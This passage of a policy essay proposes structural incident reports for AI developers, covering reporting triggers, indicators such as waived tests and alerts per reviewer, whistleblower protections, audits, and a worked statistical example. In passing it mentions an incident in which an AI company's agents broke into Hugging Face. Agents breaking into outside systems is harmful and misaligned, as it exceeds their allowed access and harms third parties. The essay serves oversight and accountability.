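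The most relevant criticism comes from What To Fix's *De-Risking Social Media Monetisation* (2026), which found that social media platforms had not adequately assessed the risks of their monetisation services, although they had launched or retired several such features during the period. Some of these critics campaign for stricter rules, but they examined different subjects and reached similar conclusions. Companies evidently don't write about their own incentives just because they have a yearly deadline. Broad questions about risk let a company describe a harm and leave out the business decision behind it, so a structural report needs narrow questions about particular decisions.

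### When a company should report

A fixed date is the best main trigger because nobody at the company has to admit that something has gone wrong. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) already uses one for the largest developers, who must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses, but they don't have to mention staffing or testing time.

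Repeated minor events should be a second trigger, because a yearly report can arrive too late. A company could be required to report whenever it finds three precursors with the same suspected cause within 90 days. OpenAI would have met that threshold by 5 July 2026, six days before its agents began breaking into Hugging Face, if someone had listed the May, June and July warnings together. The rule's main benefit might be that someone would have to keep that list. A serious event would be the third trigger, requiring an update to the latest report.

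Minor events are also far more common. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

Companies will object to the cost. Gailmard and colleagues, like the Frontier Model Forum, would leave milder events to voluntary channels, at least at first. But a page of totals doesn't get longer as the number of events grows. California's quarterly duty applies only to developers with more than US$500 million in yearly revenue, and a company of that size can afford to count its waivers. A small firm that sells CV-sorting software would need a shorter form.

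### Who should write it and who should read it

The company has to write the report because it has the records, but the manager who approved the releases shouldn't write it. The EU's Code of Practice already asks developers to separate ownership of a risk from assurance, so the person responsible for assurance could write the report. Staff whose objections managers had overruled could add their own accounts, which managers could answer but not edit.

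The choice of recipient affects how candid the author will be. Wei and Heim distinguish two goals, learning from past incidents and holding somebody accountable for them. They found that few systems pursue both, because a company that fears a fine will not volunteer its mistakes. The EU's AI Office focuses on accountability. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office has been able since August to demand documents, obtain access to models and require corrective measures from providers of general-purpose models. It can fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

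One compromise is to split the report in two. The regulator would receive the totals. A body with no power to punish, like NASA in aviation, would receive the explanations and staff comments and publish combined findings. The totals should be compulsory because companies can't be relied on to volunteer them. According to Wei and Heim, only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined a voluntary scheme modelled on NASA's.

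Dividing the report would add bureaucracy, and the United States already has at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements across 22 federal agencies. Each recipient would also need enough staff to read the reports it receives. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of US$10 million for 2024. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants incident reports to lead to investigations of root causes and early warnings of larger harms, which an office that only files reports could not provide.

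### What the main reform proposals would add

Three recent proposals contain parts of a structural report, although their authors mainly had incidents in mind.

| Proposal | Part | Does it address structural causes? |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Compulsory reports of near misses | Partly, since repeated near misses can reveal a lasting condition |
| GovAI | Coverage of training, evaluation and internal use | Partly, since managers decide on tests during this period |
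| GovAI | Independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses | Only if investigators may examine management decisions |
| GovAI | More reliable attribution of agents | No |
| GovAI | Rules on which data developers must preserve | Only if the data include plans, waivers and objections |
| GovAI | Trial of safe harbours for early, candid reports | Indirectly |
| GovAI | Repair plans, follow-up and shared lessons | Yes, if a repair can mean changing how people work |
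| Sidhu and colleagues | Boxes for organisational context and governance gaps | Yes, but with little detail |
| Sidhu and colleagues | Records of organisational changes and approvals | Yes |
| Sidhu and colleagues | Management of alert volume | Yes, since it concerns reviewers' workload |
| Wei and Heim | Reports of hazards as well as incidents | Partly, since they define hazards as conditions of a system |
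| Wei and Heim | Choice between learning and accountability | Indirectly |

GovAI says the most about what happens after a report. It notes that the EU doesn't require an independent external investigation or routine sharing of lessons. Its last recommendation would require developers to plan repairs and have someone check them.

Sidhu and colleagues come closest to specifying what a report on structural causes should contain. Their form asks for suspected contributing factors and explicitly mentions organisational and governance factors, unlike the Commission's template. But a tick beside "organisational context" could refer to a night shift or a launch date. Wei and Heim offer a framework for designing a reporting system, with seven choices such as who reports and what happens after a report. They leave safety culture and organisational processes outside their scope.

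None of the three would collect the same information about releases that went well, and inquiries into disasters lack it too. Filling that gap is the strongest reason for a separate structural report.

### What the report should contain

Five indicators would cover much of what earlier investigators had to reconstruct afterwards. Each is open to manipulation, so each needs a matching check.

| Indicator | How a company could game it | Check |
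|---|---|---|
| Planned and actual evaluation time for each release | Plan less time from the start | Compare plans for similar releases |
| Required tests waived | Remove the test from the required list | Record every change to the list |
| Safety objections overruled | Discourage people from writing them down | Survey staff anonymously |
| Alerts per human reviewer | Make the monitor less sensitive | Inspect a sample of suppressed alerts |
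| Precursors left open | Close them without a repair | Repeat the failure in a test |

Definitions matter as much as checks. Wei and Heim describe American laws that excused companies from reporting the theft of encrypted data. Companies stayed silent even when thieves had also taken the key, and states that closed the loophole had 13.1% fewer complaints about data breaches. An AI developer could similarly avoid reporting a waived test by calling the waiver a "deferral", so the rule should cover any required test not completed by the release date.

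Accurate numbers can still be ambiguous. A fall in overruled objections might mean that managers listen more or that engineers have stopped objecting. Regulators should therefore avoid setting targets for these indicators, at least at first. BP's low injury rate was accurate, but harm came from treating it as a measure of process safety.

Vague findings are another risk. A company could truthfully write that "time pressure contributed" every year without learning or changing anything. A useful finding identifies a decision, the lasting condition behind it, the releases it affected, the evidence for and against the explanation, and what the company expects to change. Report writers could also mark some answers as known, estimated or unknown, as reporters do on Sidhu and colleagues' form.

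### Records and legal liability

The totals are only as reliable as the documents they come from, so a developer would need to keep dated versions of each evaluation plan, waiver requests and the replies, written objections, staffing rosters and changes to alert settings. Sidhu and colleagues recommend logging approvals and organisational changes when they happen, in a form that reveals later tampering. They would also forbid developers to suppress alerts in the most severe categories.

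The DSA requires platforms to keep the documents supporting a risk assessment for at least three years, and SB 53 requires developers to keep any text they redact from published documents for five years. Neither period would have been long enough for Robodebt, where the crucial drafts were more than seven years old when the royal commission examined them. Keeping documents of this kind for ten years would be safer and would cost little.

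Lawyers may give the opposite advice. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that companies that fear lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records, so a reporting law could leave investigators with less evidence. The usual remedy is a safe harbour, which gives legal protection to those who meet its conditions. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme, and penalising negligent or deliberate misreporting. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports, which is some evidence that such protection matters to individuals.

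The safe harbour for structural reports should be narrow. A court could refuse to admit the report itself, as American courts do with NTSB reports in claims for damages, while a bereaved family could still obtain the original evaluation plan. If the safe harbour also covered the underlying records, a company could shield an embarrassing email by attaching it to a report. The company should also lose the protection if it knowingly files false figures.

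### Protection for staff

An outsider can't easily discover that a company has left a waiver out of its report, but an employee can. California and the EU protect such employees in different ways.

| | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees, but not contractors | Anyone who learned of a breach through work, including contractors, suppliers and former staff |
| What they can report | Breaches of law; certain safety staff can also report catastrophic risks | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act since 2 August 2026 |
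| Where they can report | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers or colleagues with power to act | The company, an authority or, in limited circumstances, the public |
| Who must prove what | If the worker shows that reporting contributed to the retaliation, the employer must prove it would have acted anyway | The employer must prove that its action was unrelated |

An engineer may want to report that their employer cut a three-week evaluation to one week. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California protects any employee who reports such a cut if it breaks a promise in the company's published framework. If the framework made no such promise, the engineer might be protected only if they are a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents.

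That employee would need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger. The danger would have to result from a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over US$1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Few people would have reasonable cause to believe that about one missing fortnight. The single-incident rule is especially unhelpful for reporting structural causes, because it excludes a condition that harms hundreds of people one at a time.

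Lawmakers narrowed the bill before passing it. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, one amendment removed whistleblower protections for contractors, whom developers often hire to test their models. One critic quoted in San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* complained that lawmakers had "winnowed" the protections down to certain people and certain threats. The state's fine for retaliation is at most US$10,000, or 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. A worker can also sue for damages, which is probably a stronger deterrent.

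SB 53 includes one mechanism that a structural report could use. The largest developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, update them monthly on any investigation, and share the disclosures and responses with officers and directors every quarter. The report could state how many disclosures the company received and how many led to a change. Sidhu and colleagues found explicit arrangements for escalation or whistleblowing in the public safety policies of only four of eleven developers.

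European law covers more people, but the engineer still has to point to a breach. In their guide to the EU's Whistleblowing Directive, Koivula and Koch explain that it also protects people who report attempts to evade the spirit of a law. An employee may disclose a trade secret if this is necessary to expose a breach and serves the public interest. They consider it unclear whether the directive protects people who report risks that come only from a company's internal use of a model, which is where the Hugging Face incident began.

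The AI Office has its own anonymous channel, the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, which lets staff answer follow-up questions without giving their names. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office aims to confirm receipt within seven working days and to explain what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

A law on structural reports should close the gap that both systems leave. It should protect anyone, including a contractor, who honestly corrects or adds to the report, even if every decision they describe was legal.

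### Checking and publishing the report

Auditors don't need to examine every release. Suppose a company has eight releases and conceals waivers in two of them. An auditor who picks three releases at random and checks them thoroughly has a 64% chance of including at least one of the two:

1 − (6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6) ≈ 0.64

With five releases, the chance rises to 89%. The company must not know in advance which releases the auditor will pick, and the auditor must see the original records.

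Such access may be getting easier to obtain. AVERI, an organisation launched in January 2026 to develop audits of frontier AI, argues that credible audits depend on deep, secure access to non-public information, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI also endorsed the bill that became Illinois's SB 315. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports that the proposed federal FRONTIER Act would combine independent audits with incident reporting. But the first round of audits under the DSA had much the same weaknesses as the assessments, which is a reason not to expect too much from audits alone. A regulator should choose the auditor, or at least approve it, and specify which records to check.

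Trade secrets become a serious objection when reports are published. A competitor could learn something from a list of failed tests or a schedule of future launches, but much less from the number of days a company spent testing a model already on sale. A sensible default would be to publish the five indicators and the promised repairs six months after the reporting period, and to withhold technical details. SB 53 already has a suitable rule for other published documents, which lets developers redact trade secrets but requires them to describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can.

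Current practice is more secretive. California exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and covered employees' reports from its public records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, combined information about incidents each year, but there are so few developers that keeping them anonymous may mean leaving out almost everything of interest. In Europe, the Commission refused to release one large platform's 2023 DSA risk assessment. The European Ombudsman (2026) found maladministration in the case, about 20 months after the September 2024 complaint. A law that sets a publication date would avoid that kind of dispute.

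### A completed report

An invented developer made eight releases last year. Its report begins with a table of all eight, including those that went well.

| Release | Evaluation days planned | Evaluation days used | Tests waived | Objections overruled | Incident within 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 | No |
| B | 15 | 12 | 1 | 0 | No |
| C | 15 | 15 | 0 | 1 | No |
| D | 15 | 5 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
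| E | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | No |
| F | 15 | 8 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| G | 15 | 11 | 1 | 0 | No |
| H | 20 | 7 | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Total | 120 | 83 | 11 | 6 | 3 |

The developer used 69% of the evaluation time it had planned. All the lost time came from the five releases with waivers, which received 43 of their 80 planned days.

The other two indicators cover the whole year. In the first quarter, ten reviewers handled 24,000 alerts, or 40 each per working day. By the fourth quarter, eight reviewers faced 48,000, or 100 each per day. In an eight-hour day, the time available for each alert fell from 12 minutes to less than five. The company also logged 14 precursors and left six open at the end of the year. Two of the six concerned the same weakness in its test environment, and that weakness later contributed to the incident after release H.

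The main finding might read as follows:

> For releases D, F and H, managers announced launch dates before the test environment was ready, then waived nine tests to meet them. The two waivers for releases B and G were for duplicate tests. From now on, a late test environment will delay the launch. We expect no more than two waivers next year.

A reader can check this finding against the records and see a year later whether the promise was kept. The report would also have to mention release C, where managers overruled an objection and nothing went wrong.

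### Whether the waivers mattered

All three incidents followed releases with waivers, but chance alone would produce this result about 18% of the time. There are 56 ways to distribute three incidents among eight releases, and in ten of them all three fall among the five releases with waivers. This is the strongest association possible with five waived releases and three incidents, so this company's yearly figures could not have settled whether waivers make incidents more likely.

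A recipient with reports from several companies can pool them to get stronger evidence. Suppose five developers file the same form and together describe 40 releases. Incidents follow nine of the 20 releases with waivers (45%) and two of the 20 without (10%). Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small tables, gives about a 3% chance of a gap at least this large in either direction if waivers made no difference. The incident rate is 4.5 times as high with waivers, although the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1.1 to 18.

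This is decent evidence that waivers and incidents go together, but it doesn't show that waivers cause incidents. Something else may lead to both, a problem known as confounding. The size of a release is an obvious candidate, because a major new model has more tests to waive and more ways to fail. The same 40 releases could divide like this:

| | Incidents with waivers | Incidents without waivers |
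|---|---|---|
| Major new models | 9 of 18 (50%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Minor updates | 0 of 2 (0%) | 0 of 16 (0%) |
| All releases | 9 of 20 (45%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |

In this version, waivers make no difference. Half of the major releases lead to an incident with or without them, and the overall gap appears only because managers seldom waive tests for minor updates. A regulator that banned waivers because of the bottom row would delay launches without preventing any incidents.

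Recording the size of each release would address that explanation but not others. A deadline might lead managers to waive tests and engineers to write careless code, in which case banning waivers would remove only part of the danger. A badly run company might have many waivers and many incidents for unrelated reasons. Releases from the same company also tend to resemble one another, so 40 releases from five companies contain less information than the 40 independent releases assumed in calculating the 3% figure. If an analyst tried five independent indicators, none of which mattered, there would be a 23% chance that at least one would appear statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

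Confounding can also hide a real effect. If managers waive tests only for releases they have good reason to think are safe, waivers will look less dangerous than they are.

The recipient can reduce these problems by choosing the main comparison in advance, comparing releases of similar size, and following each company before and after it changes its rules. An experiment would be better. For minor updates, a developer could refuse half of waiver requests at random and compare the results. The refused releases would get the full tests the company had already planned, so the main drawback would be some delay.
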